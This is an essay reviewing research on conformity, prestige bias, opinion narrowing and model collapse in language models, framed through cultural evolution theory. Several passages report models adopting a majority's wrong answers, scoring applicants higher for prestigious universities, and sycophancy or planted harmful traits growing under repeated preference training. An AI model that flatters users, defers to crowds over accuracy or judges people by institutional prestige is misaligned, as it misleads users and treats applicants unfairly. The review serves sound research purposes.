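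Like Asch's result, these findings do not demonstrate conformist transmission in the strict sense, because an unbiased copier would also follow a unanimous group. To detect an exaggerated response to majorities, researchers have to show the model a divided group and vary the size of the majority.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, did this with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. They told a model what every other member of a group thought and asked which opinion it supported. Let m be the majority's margin, from −1 when everyone holds the second opinion to 1 when everyone holds the first. The chance that the model chose the first opinion followed an S-shaped curve:

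P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the model's own lean towards one opinion, regardless of the group. De Marzo and colleagues took the formula from the physics of magnets, but it can be restated in terms of cultural evolution. If a model has no lean and the group is almost evenly split, each extra percentage point of support raises the model's chance of agreeing by about β points, compared with one point for an unbiased copier. A model with β above 1 is therefore a conformist in the strict sense, at least when the group is closely divided. When 70% of the group holds an opinion (m = 0.4), a model with no lean agrees 69% of the time at β = 1 and 83% at β = 2, close to the 84.5% that Kunst and Mesoudi's formula gives for moderately strong conformity.

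A majority can hold a group of models to an opinion they would otherwise lean against, but only if β is above 1 and the lean is small. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition in Gemma 3 27B, about 60% in Gemini and 30% in ChatGPT. Groups of Gemma models that started evenly divided settled on classifying people by gender self-identification, whereas groups that started with 90% in favour of classification by biological sex almost always kept that view. No initial majority could keep the Gemma groups in favour of fossil fuels over renewable energy.

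The lean h is a content bias, and it can hide conformity. With β = 2 and a lean of −0.2, a model would agree with a 70% majority 69% of the time, about as often as an unbiased copier would. Researchers therefore need to measure the whole curve of agreement against majority size.

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) had already reported such curves for opinions that gave models no reason to prefer one side. The more capable models of the time had steeper curves, while GPT-3.5 Turbo went slightly against small majorities. In most models the majority's influence weakened as groups grew, even when the split stayed the same. None of the formulas for copying predicts this, because they include only the share of demonstrators who hold each variant.

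Outside the laboratory, the relationship between how common a form is and how often agents use it seems closer to a straight line. In June 2026, AI agents left notes for one another on a public wiki, and *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) compared what each agent wrote with what it could see. An agent's chance of using one of two competing forms, such as "relay" or "bridge", rose almost in proportion to that form's share of the page, with slopes between 0.79 and 0.94, where 1 would be exact proportion. Some habits persisted regardless of what was on the page, and agents that saw only "confirmed" still wrote it in capitals 14% of the time. Simple copying models with no term for prestige or quality reproduced most of the pattern.

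The experiments on opinion pairs showed models everyone's choices at once, a format that Acerbi and colleagues suspected of creating conformity in people. The wiki agents instead added to a page that others had started. This difference in setting may not fully explain the difference in results, because choosing a word is also a different task from choosing a side on a social question. The wiki result is what one would expect from the pretraining objective.

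### Accuracy and acceptance as reasons to conform

People follow others for at least two reasons. They think the others may know better (informational conformity), or they want to be accepted or avoid conflict (normative conformity). The pretraining objective doesn't reward a network for being accepted, so normative conformity in a model would be more surprising than informational conformity.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tests for conformity with a question that has no correct answer. A group of 20 must vote on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt tells the model that it privately prefers the apple, but that everyone it asked before the vote favours the banana. To test for normative conformity, Bito and colleagues changed a sentence about the social situation. The ballot was either secret or public, the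 vote would or would not count in a performance review, and the others were either permanent colleagues or strangers. To test for informational conformity, they varied whether the model was told that the others had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, or that the others had not. They ran each version 120 times, swapping the fruits to cancel any preference between them.

When four people favoured the other fruit, four of the six models conformed more often on a public ballot than on a secret one. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public ballot but conformed much more when the vote would count in a performance review. Llama 3.1 70B already conformed 100% of the time on a public ballot, so its rate could not rise further. Llama 3.1 8B did not respond to any of the social cues or to the information about the room. The other five models all conformed more when the other people knew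 the room.

Making the ballot public gives the model no information about fruit, so informational conformity cannot explain the first result. But the experiment gave the model a character to play, with a name, a private preference and colleagues. People who write about office votes know that employees behave differently when the boss will see their names. A model that writes a plausible continuation of the scene will therefore vote with the group, whether or not it has anything like a wish for acceptance.

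Bito and colleagues looked for such a difference inside Llama 3.1 70B by comparing its internal activity with and without each kind of pressure. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two kinds shifted the activity in different directions. This suggests the model processes the two situations differently, but it would also need to do that to write convincing characters.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes (2026)* addresses part of this worry by removing the instructions. Its agents had a private belief that conflicted with the apparent mood of a group conversation. Across eight models, removing the goal of fitting in from the prompt reduced conformity by about 14 percentage points on average, and removing the statement that others seemed supportive reduced it by about 3. The agents still conformed with both removed. When asked in private after the discussion, they also underestimated how much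 of the group privately disagreed, putting it 14 to 38 points below the actual 80%.

Models that conform mainly to be right should copy most when copying helps. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity (2025)* reports that nine models chose an option more often, and with more confidence, as the evidence for it grew stronger. In the search game in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments (2026)*, however, language models copied often without being selective about when it would help. They copied other players 77% of the time, compared with 54% for people. Among two kinds of programmed player that search by statistical rules, those that copied more also scored much higher, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90, but for the language models the correlation was only 0.25.

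Conformity also depends on who the others are. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), seven participants gave the same wrong answer to a question with a single correct one. The 12 open models tested answered without reasoning first.

| How the prompt described the seven participants | How often the model adopted their wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No description | 13.3% |
| Members of the model's own group | 16.7% |
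| Members of another group | 7.6% |
| "Safety-aligned" | 19.6% |
| Not safety-aligned | 6.2% |

The groups were AI systems and people, different families of models, or Blue and Green. When the wrong answer came from the other group, the meaningless colours had the largest effect, cutting conformity to 4.2%. A human majority did not significantly reduce conformity. In a 1990 study that Soffer and colleagues cite, people adopted an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time when nobody mentioned groups, 58% when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from another. The models' conformity also rose with their own group and fell with another, but the rise was smaller than in people.

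When the models reasoned before answering, conformity to the undescribed majority fell by half, to 6.7%, and most of the effects of group membership disappeared. The leading models of late 2026 routinely reason at length, so these biases may matter less for them on questions with a checkable answer. Reasoning reduces the biases less on questions without one, such as the vote on the fruit.

### Prestige in the prompt and prestige in the weights

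The second part of the experiment by Bito and colleagues comes close to testing prestige bias as the theory defines it. The model read a record of earlier meetings in which a participant called agent_57 spoke first, others said they agreed, and the group adopted agent_57's proposal. Nothing in the record showed that agent_57 was good at choosing decorations. In four of the six models, agent_57's opinion about the fruit then carried more weight than the opinion of someone who had not appeared in the record.

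In another test, the record mentioned that agent_57 wore a green shirt, and a different participant in a green shirt then gave the opinion. Three models followed this person more than someone in a yellow shirt, one did the opposite, and two did not respond to either. Human admirers copy irrelevant traits along with useful ones, whereas this test measured whether an irrelevant trait gave its wearer influence. The evidence that it did is weak.

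Credentials have a similar effect. The label "safety-aligned" in Soffer and colleagues' experiment has little to do with chemistry or comparing line lengths, yet it raised conformity to wrong answers by about half. *Who Endorsed It? (2026)* measures how the influence of an endorsement depends on the endorser's expertise in scientific, legal and medical questions, and reports that models can be steered away from the bias. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts (2026)* sets out a stricter design, which holds the evidence and the disagreement fixed and changes only the source's label. Such a design should also check whether the label makes the model's answers more or less accurate, because a model that trusts a cardiologist about the heart may be making a sensible inference.

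The prompt supplies the prestige in these experiments, but other researchers name a famous institution and rely on what the model learned about its prestige in training. Howell, Wang and colleagues did this in *Prestige over merit* (2026, first released in September 2025), an audit of AI peer review. They asked GPT-4o-mini to act as editor and reviewer for ten published scientific papers. They replaced the real authors with every combination of 40 invented names and four real universities. Harvard and Stanford represented high prestige, and a less prominent public university in each one's state represented low prestige.

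The same papers scored 1.0% lower with the editor and 0.6% lower with the reviewer when they were attributed to less prominent universities. The reviewer also recommended rejection 7.2% of the time, rather than 6.7%. The authors' apparent race and gender changed scores by 0.3% or less on average. Women fared worse relative to men at the less prominent universities than at the famous ones, and this was the only combined effect that remained significant after a strict statistical correction. These differences are small, and they were measured in one fairly weak model on papers that a leading journal had already accepted. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for papers closer to the borderline.

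*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) reports three similar experiments in which four models gave scores from 0 to 10 to job, loan, scholarship and grant applicants with identical credentials.

| What changed | Average difference in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead of the University of Guayaquil, Ecuador | +0.30 | 0.18 to 0.42 |
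| Arabic instead of Anglo name | +0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 |
| Latino instead of Anglo name | +0.07 | −0.03 to 0.18 |
| Prestigious instead of obscure university, with country balanced | +0.19 | 0.09 to 0.28 |
| Published in *Nature* instead of an obscure journal | +1.94 | 1.81 to 2.06 |

The journal has by far the largest effect, but that effect is also the easiest to defend. Publication in *Nature* is evidence that demanding reviewers approved of the work, whereas a university's name adds little once the credentials are the same. The contrast between the two journals was also extreme, and Leyva-Vázquez edits the obscure one.

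Both teams suggest that institutions mattered more than names because developers worked to remove racial and gender bias during post-training but did not address academic snobbery. If so, biases from the training text survive where raters gave no feedback, as the cultural analogy predicts.

Howell and colleagues have some evidence that the models still contain associations that they don't act on. They had a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, write 8,000 CVs for the same names and universities. In these CVs, 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women had tenure. Among full-time American faculty, the figures are 53.7% and 40.8%. So a model can associate women with less successful careers while a similar model scores their papers almost the same as men's. Howell and colleagues also cite an audit of nine models in which biases that hardly showed in the final ratings appeared in the probabilities the models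 gave to alternative ratings.

But neither team tested a base model, and post-training isn't the only possible explanation. The training text contains much more writing that condemns judging applicants by race than writing that condemns favoring applicants from MIT, so a model could have learned both attitudes before any rater saw its answers. A university also tells an evaluator more about an applicant's training than a name does, so even an evaluator that had never been corrected might give it more weight. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache go too far when they conclude that training has eliminated measurable discrimination by name, since their interval for Arabic names includes an effect two thirds as large as MIT's advantage. Running the same applications through base models and their post-trained versions would show which stage produced the difference.

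### Inherited content or a rule of copying

A model might defer to majorities and famous universities because its training text is full of people who do. Novels describe newcomers who fall in with the crowd, and psychology textbooks describe Asch's experiment. A model that defers for this reason has inherited a piece of content, as it might inherit a taboo on eating eel. A rule of copying would instead operate during training and affect which other norms the network acquired, so that views held by majorities or respected writers ended up stronger than their frequency would make them. Only such a rule would support the stronger prediction of the cultural analogy, but a model can respond the same way in conversation whether it learned by such a rule or only inherited the content.

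*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) assumes rather than shows that training data contains people's ideas about which sources are credible, and that models implicitly learn these ideas from it. But some experiments show that describing a human bias can be enough to produce it in a model.

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) studied loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Psychologists measure it with a number λ, which is 1 for someone who weighs the two equally and 2 for someone who gives losses double weight. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave GPT-4o and a Qwen model the abstract of one of three reviews of research on people, then offered the models a series of coin-toss bets.

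| λ reported for people in the abstract | GPT-4o's own λ | Qwen's own λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

The third review reported 1.31, and the models' answers after reading it fell in between. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no abstract, so the abstract that reported the strongest bias made it much more biased, even though that paper described loss aversion as a disproportionate tendency. Full papers had a similar effect.

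This result is weaker than it looks. The prompt told the models to answer using only the text provided, so they may have been following instructions when they acted like the people in the abstract. Another experiment avoided this problem by not telling the models to rely on the text. Its prompt described a fictitious study in which most people were either loss-averse or drawn to risk, then asked the models which bets they would accept. Both models again tended toward the same preference as the people in the study. The number of participants, 43 or 10,583, made no difference, though anyone who treated the participants as a source of information should have trusted the larger study more.

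The models also adopted preferences that the people they read about did not have. In a further experiment, they read that people preferred 28 units of one invented currency to 26 units of another whose units were worth the same. This choice is explained by the larger amount, but the models still came to favour the first currency, about as strongly as when people had chosen it even though it was the smaller amount.

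All of these descriptions were in the prompt, so the experiments cannot show that textbooks about bias have the same effect when they are in the training data. They plausibly do, because documents about AI behaving well or badly changed models' choices in training experiments by Tice and colleagues.

Soffer and colleagues found that an ally who gives the right answer doesn't reduce conformity in models as it does in people. When one other person gave Asch's subjects the right answer, conformity fell from about 32% to 5.5%. In the models, an ally from the same group as the majority made no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. This suggests that models aren't only acting out descriptions of conformity, since they should then also reproduce the ally effect, which is one of its best-known details.

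However, results in other experiments came closer to the human pattern. Zhu and colleagues reduced conformity by adding a participant who gave a different wrong answer. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama 3 70B's conformity in one setting fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six to three. The models do not consistently show any one pattern, which counts a little against the idea that they are imitating textbook accounts of Asch's experiments.

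Vintage models offer a cleaner test of whether models conform because their training text describes Asch's experiments. The text used to train talkie ends two decades before Asch published, although it includes plenty of fiction about people who go along with a crowd. If talkie's base version conforms about as much as its modern twin, descriptions of the experiments are not the cause. The fiction, a tendency to continue patterns, or both could still be the cause.

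Changing the training text is the only direct way to test for a copying rule. In the experiments on formal writing and tagged definitions, models learned during training to favour some sources over others, based on agreement and reliability. They learned this rule from text, so it may not always be possible to separate a copying rule from inherited content. A model could learn from its text whom to believe and then use that to learn other things, much as Heyes thinks children do.

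### Survey answers and the most common view

A survey question asks for an opinion without telling the model what a group thinks, so the answer depends more on what the model learned in training. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the distribution of each model's answers to questions from polls of the American public with the distribution of respondents' answers, both overall and within 60 demographic groups. The models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change.

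Base models' answers were most similar to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, whereas post-training with human feedback brought OpenAI's models closer to the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. Post-training also narrowed the range of answers. One post-trained model, text-davinci-003, assigned more than 99% probability to approving of Joe Biden. On many questions, it gave the most common answer among liberals and moderates and did not reflect the disagreement within those groups.

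In the same year, *Which Humans?*, by Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and colleagues, compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT models with those of people in different countries. The models' answers were most like those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The resemblance declined with cultural distance from the United States (a correlation of −0.70).

The models in both studies are long out of date, but later work found the same narrowing. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with post-trained ones and found that the base models' answers were generally closer to the spread of human answers. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied considerably more than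 the responses of 21 leading models.

Base models thus come closer to unbiased copying, and much of the collapse onto a single answer happens during post-training. This agrees with the mathematics of post-training, in which a modest majority of raters preferring an answer can make the model give it almost every time. The move towards the opinions of liberal and educated people makes sense if raters and developers rewarded answers they liked, but would be odd if post-training only exaggerated whatever was most common in the text.

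An unbiased copier of text will sound most like the people who write the most, so a national population is also the wrong benchmark for it. The results of *Which Humans?* are therefore compatible with unbiased copying, prestige bias or developers choosing their sources carefully. Telling these explanations apart would require counting how often each view appears in the training text.

Averages can hide the narrowing. Suppose half a country answers 1 and the other half 9 when asked how acceptable divorce is on a ten-point scale. A model that always answers 5 matches the national average, but nobody in the country gave that answer. A model that answers 1 half the time and 9 the other half reproduces the country's distribution of answers, but each user who asks it for advice will hear only one side.

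Even a single, stable answer can change under social pressure. Zhu and colleagues included the questions that Santurkar's team had used, and models shifted their answers to those towards the other participants' opinions too. A model's survey score therefore describes its answers when it has seen no one else's opinion, and these may differ from its answers after a user has explained what all their friends think.

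## Chains in which models learn from other models' output

Cultural evolution theory is mostly about repeated copying, in which a bias too weak to notice in one round can determine the outcome after twenty. Chains of language models are a natural way to test the theory, and researchers build them in two ways. In a retelling chain, a model rewrites a text, a fresh copy of the model rewrites the result, and so on, while the weights stay fixed. In a training chain, researchers train each model on text generated by the previous one, so earlier models' writing shapes later models' weights, as human writing does in pretraining.

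Ordinary pretraining increasingly resembles a chain in which models learn from other models' output. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that the share of web text written or edited by models is growing at an accelerating rate. Because developers train on web text, older models increasingly influence the style and norms of newer ones.

### Retelling with fixed weights

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced this kind of chain in 1932 to study human memory. *From Storytelling to Facebook* describes a modern experiment of the same kind, in which 1,080 people retold short stories in chains of three. Each story had two versions that differed in one detail, so the researchers could compare how well each version survived. For example, one version of a report of a hospital outbreak named contaminated faeces as the likely source.

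People in such chains pass on negative information more readily than positive, and information that fits a stereotype more readily than information that contradicts it. In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield had ChatGPT summarise the same kind of material and found many of the same content biases. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* takes this as a sign that the biases also operate outside the laboratory, because the model learned from what people wrote online. But ChatGPT had also been through post-training, which could have added or removed biases. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also found a difference between ChatGPT and people. It counted what retellers invented as well as what they kept, and people invented more than ChatGPT did.

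Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran much longer chains to look for cultural attractors, which are forms that repeated copying pulls a text towards wherever it starts. They gave six models 20 human-written texts and told them to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Each chain had 50 steps. The researchers measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were, and fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial one:

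x_end = I + s·x_start

If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the whole chain brings every text closer to an attractor at I ÷ (1 − s), whose strength is 1 − s. Suppose positivity is scored from −1 to 1, I is 0.3 and s is 0.25. The attractor is then at 0.4. A gloomy text that starts at −0.8 ends the first chain at 0.1, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.8 ends it at 0.5. A second chain moves them to 0.325 and 0.425.

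Toxicity had the strongest attractor, which was close to zero. Length had a weaker one, whose position varied by model. GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. The pull was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, but that alone means little, since a chain that gradually loses information about its starting text will usually produce a slope below 1. The attractors' positions are more informative. In two models that Perez and colleagues tested before and after post-training, the positions for toxicity and positivity hardly changed, although post-training strengthened the pull away from toxicity. Much of the models' politeness therefore seems to come from pretraining, perhaps because developers had already filtered the pretraining text.

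In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) followed opinions and moral emotions, which are closer to norms than toxicity or length, through 100 steps. They told each copy of Gemini 3 Flash to share the important parts of a message with the next AI, and ran each chain 100 times.

| What they followed | At the start | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Details in a news story about libraries | 26 | 8.8 |
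| Gap between the most and least certain of ten texts (0–10 scale) | 4.81 | 0.60 |
| Viewpoints in a balanced text on data privacy | 3 | 0.9 |
| Privacy texts that still acknowledged trade-offs | 100% | 59% |
| Angry posts that still read as angry | 100% | 94% |
| Disgusted posts that still read as disgusted | 100% | 4% |

Place names stayed in the texts, but hedges such as "likely to increase" often disappeared within a step or two. Timid and overconfident texts both moved towards the same moderate confidence. In the privacy text, a framework with numbered considerations tended to replace "one perspective emphasizes". The outputs seldom favored one side, but they often left out that people disagreed and what each side thought.

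The loss of disgust matters most for norms, because the disgusted post expressed moral condemnation and most often ended up hopeful. In Leibo and colleagues' account, people learn norms from disapproval, which is lost when a retelling keeps the events but drops the condemnation. The evidence is thin, though, because each emotion was represented by only one post about changing jobs, and anger, which can also express disapproval, survived. Much also depended on the audience. When Ghafouri and Ferrara had the model pass the final message to a human reader, the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27% in that one step. They suspect that training the model to be helpful has taught it to be encouraging.

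Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested which political arguments survive. One text gave four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes, and another gave four about a controversial speaker on campus. Arguments that people find persuasive kept 25% of their key ideas, while weaker ones kept 14%. Arguments for and against each proposal survived about equally. When models passed on each argument separately, the advantage of the strong ones mostly disappeared. The strong arguments, such as the cost of housing, were also the ones that come readily to mind, so they are probably common in the training text. Chains like these could therefore make familiar arguments even more dominant without favouring either side.

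### How repeated learning brings out a learner's bias

Iterated learning is a theory of what each generation in a training chain passes to the next. Each learner sees a sample of the previous learner's output, forms a belief from it and produces a sample for the next learner. The learner also has a prior, which is its expectations before seeing any data. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a 2007 proof by Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish that if the learners reason by Bayes' rule, such a chain converges to their prior, so what the first learner saw eventually makes no difference.

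A single round of the copying formulas cannot show this. Return to the dinner guests and suppose that 70% of human texts favour bringing a gift. A hypothetical learner reads 90 texts, and its prior has the weight of another 10 texts, of which only 20% favour the gift. On average, a share p in the text becomes

p′ = (90p + 10 × 0.2) ÷ 100 = 0.9p + 0.02

The first learner's share is 65%, close enough to 70% that a survey might miss the difference. If each later learner reads only its predecessor's output, the original majority disappears by the fifth generation. Mixing in human text limits the fall:

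| Share of human text from generation 2 on | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Generation 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 50% | 37% | 26% | 20% |
| 10% | 65% | 53% | 47% | 44% | 44% |
| 50% | 65% | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |

Reading more texts slows the process. With 990 texts instead of 90, the prior would count for 1% of the total instead of 10%, and the share would still be about 61% after 20 generations without new human text.

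Weak tendencies also accumulate in experiments with people. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes studies in which adults learned a miniature language from the previous participant's output. The first participants saw unpredictable variation, such as two forms used at random. Each learner tended only weakly to make the language more regular, but the variation eventually disappeared.

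Chance also removes variants, even if learners have no bias. A norm found in one text in 1,000 will be absent from a random sample of 1,000 texts about 37% of the time (0.999^1000). Once it is gone, an unbiased copier cannot bring it back, but new arrivals from outside can. Population geneticists call this kind of random change drift.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested how well drift accounts for losses in training chains. The simplest models only counted sequences of up to three words in *On the Origin of Species* or *Moby-Dick*. After 12 generations of training on their own output, they had lost about four fifths of their rare words. Le predicted the share of the original rare words lost from word frequencies alone, without fitting anything to the results, and was never off by more than 3 percentage points. When 30% of each generation's text came from the book,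 about three quarters of the rare words survived. Keeping all past text prevented any loss.

### Five predictions about model collapse

Machine learning researchers call this kind of deterioration model collapse. In a 2024 letter to *Nature*, *Cultural evolution can help to interpret AI model collapse*, Smith, Kirby and colleagues linked it to cultural evolution. Guo and colleagues then looked for effects that the theory predicts but simple deterioration does not. They ran Llama 2 and Mistral models, each with 7 billion weights, through ten generations. Every generation started from the same pretrained weights and trained on 50,000 passages written by the previous one.

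| Prediction | Does it separate the theory from simple deterioration? | Result for Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rare constructions disappear before common ones, along the same curve as in people | Partly | The rarest quarter kept 32% of their diversity and the commonest 88%; the curve closely matched human data |
| Irregular forms become regular | No | Regularity rose from 0.62 to 0.87 in English, and also rose in German and Turkish |
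| Constructions that depend on context disappear before purely grammatical ones | Partly | They lasted 4.2 generations on average, against 8.7 |
| Similar meanings take increasingly similar forms, then the pattern breaks down | Yes | The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3, then fell to 0.31 |
| Word use becomes narrower | No | The measure, the slope of the word-frequency curve, fell from 1.07 to 0.82 |

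Guo and colleagues report that all five predictions held in both models. The fourth, that systematic patterns grow and then decline, is critical because simple deterioration should produce only the decline. In iterated learning, these patterns should grow at first because a learner that sees only a sample does better with a systematic language. But if learners don't need to be understood, the language then becomes too simple to express much.

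The early rise might have come from cleaning up messy text, so Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with text that was already perfectly regular. The score still rose before it fell, but only from 0.52 to 0.54. They also tried filtering the output. Keeping a random 70% of passages made no difference by generation 10, but keeping the 70% that a larger model judged most informative and coherent held the score at 0.48. This supports the idea that language keeps its structure only if it has to communicate something.

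Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Constructions such as rhetorical questions may disappear early because they are rare, in which case the third prediction adds little to the first. The measure for the fifth prediction is also odd, since a flatter word-frequency curve would ordinarily mean more equal use of common and rare words. More importantly, every result is about the structure of language, and a model that regularises "wrung" to "wringed" would not necessarily treat minority opinions the same way.

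### Political lean and character over generations

Two experiments came closer to studying values. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained small base models on five mixtures of tweets by US senators, ranging from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing. They added each generation's output to the pool of text for the next and used another language model to rate the tweets' political lean.

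Neutral tweets tended to become more common, and tweets at both extremes became rarer. The average position became more moderate in strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing chains, moved further left in a mildly left-wing chain, and crossed over to the left in a mildly right-wing chain. A single attractor slightly left of centre would explain all three outcomes. Iterated learning predicts this kind of pattern, in which the same learner amplifies, weakens or reverses a bias depending on where the text lies relative to the learner's own preference. The experiment can't show where the preference came from, because the models had already been pretrained on other text.

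In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a trait and checked whether the trait grew stronger in its successors. They tested seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and a tendency to give harmful advice. Each new model started from the original weights and trained on its predecessor's answers to personal dilemmas or on documents its predecessor wrote.

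Traits mostly stayed level or faded. Of 270 runs with documents, only 12 showed amplification. In one run of the chat version, optimism grew from a starting set of 24 examples, but adding two more examples made it decline. When Roe and colleagues repeated the original 24-example run ten times with the same settings and different random numbers, the growth never returned. Chains with several hundred answers per generation could keep a trait steady for 20 generations. The few models whose traits grew usually became incoherent, and one eventually produced almost nothing but lucky emojis.

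Roe and colleagues' results fit fairly well with the theory that a chain moves towards the learner's prior, though they did not test the theory directly. A trait that researchers have planted is foreign to the original model, so it should fade, and more slowly if each generation has more examples. A bias that the model already had can grow, so these findings are compatible with bias accumulating in other chains, as in an earlier experiment that Roe and colleagues cite, where GPT-2's political bias grew as it trained on its own articles.

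Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues rewarded each model for answering like its latest predecessor and unlike the original, and they carried the weights forward from each generation to the next. Traits grew reliably, often while the answers still made sense. When each generation instead restarted from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared. This is closer to the developmental analogy than the cultural one, because a repeated reward pushed the model in one direction. If users keep preferring flattery and a developer keeps updating the same model on their ratings, sycophancy could grow this way even if the amount of flattery in the pretraining text never changed.

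### Norms in a web that models help to write

No experiment has tracked a set of norms through repeated pretraining on a realistic mix of human and model-written text, so anyone forecasting which norms would become more common has to combine the results for language, retellings and political lean.

Rare norms are the most likely to disappear. If a Yasawan food taboo appears in fewer texts than a rare word in Le's books does, drift alone could remove it from model-written text within a few generations. The taboo would then survive in a training corpus only if developers kept the older human documents or people went on writing about it. Norms that many texts mention independently are much safer. Among these, the retelling and tweet experiments suggest that polite, moderate and encouraging norms would become more common, while norms that depend on strong condemnation or on knowing which group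 holds them would become less common.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the text models write. In the tweet chains that Kovač and colleagues used to study quality and diversity, there was almost no decline when models wrote a sixteenth of the new text. The decline grew as their share rose to half, then levelled off. The effects also stayed mostly within one kind of writing. When the researchers trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia together, the properties of one source rarely predicted what happened to the others.

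This separation matters because model-written text is spreading unevenly. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* attributes about four fifths of the growth in this text to sites on the edge of the web, which have few links to well-connected sites. The most central sites have the least model-written text. Norms for product descriptions or small-business advice might therefore drift before those in major reference works. Developers who favour well-known sources would slow the drift, but they would also use less text from small communities whose sites are on the edge.

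Filtering can increase the loss of rare words. When Le kept the half of each generation's output to which the model assigned the highest probability, a pretrained model retained 5% of its rare words after ten generations, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. The filter works like conformist transmission because it favours text similar to the rest. Models that choose text for other models may also favour model-written prose. Laurito, Davis and colleagues found in *AI–AI bias* (2025) that language models chose items with model-written descriptions more often than people did.

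Copying can also preserve norms that people have abandoned. Le trained chains of models on the home cities of 2,000 fictional people, 40% of whom moved between generations. With 30% new human text, models that inherited their predecessor's weights named a former city for 21% of people. Models that restarted from pretrained weights did so for 8%, and models trained entirely on current text did so for at most 3%. Attitudes to divorce could lag in the same way, although they change far more slowly than the home cities in Le's experiment.

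Le connects these outdated answers to a puzzle that the anthropologist Alan Rogers described in 1988, in which easy copying spreads until outdated copies cancel out its benefit. In Le's version, people can ask a model or find out for themselves. If finding out uses up 30% of the value of a right answer, people keep switching to the model until its accuracy has fallen to 70%, and on average they end up no better off than before the model existed. Easy ways to check the model's answers would prevent this outcome.

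Checking would help less with norms than with facts, because norms depend on what people accept. If enough people follow a model's advice that dinner guests needn't bring gifts, the advice becomes correct. New human writing would then confirm the model's bias instead of correcting it.

### Whose biases the chain brings out

These experiments support the cultural analogy in that the mathematics of human and biological inheritance also applies to chains of models, almost exactly in Le's simplest case. But the same mathematics also weakens the analogy, because it implies that the outcome of a long chain depends more on the learner than on the original text. Human chains drift towards what people find memorable or easy to learn, while chains of models drift towards what suits the models. The more generations separate a model from human writing, the less its values need to resemble those of any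 human culture.

The biases of models and people partly overlap. Guo and colleagues found that rare forms disappeared from their models' language along nearly the same curve as in people. Models and people may differ in how they treat emotion, since people in retelling experiments favour negative information, whereas the Gemini chains turned moral disgust into hope. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not run human chains with the same posts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

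It is also unclear how much of a model's bias originates in the model itself. In most of the training chains, each generation started again from weights that developers had already pretrained on human text, and those weights served as the prior. A preference for moderate politics in such a chain could be culture inherited from that text, or it could come from raters if the starting model had been post-trained.

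Le's simplest models had no such inheritance. By generation 12, the word-counting model trained on Darwin produced strings such as "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected". A small network that learned from scratch, one character at a time, kept only 4% of its rare words after six generations. Both models lost the ability to write sentences in which a moral view could appear, rather than drifting towards an alien morality. This suggests that the coherent preferences of larger models come mostly from human text and human ratings.
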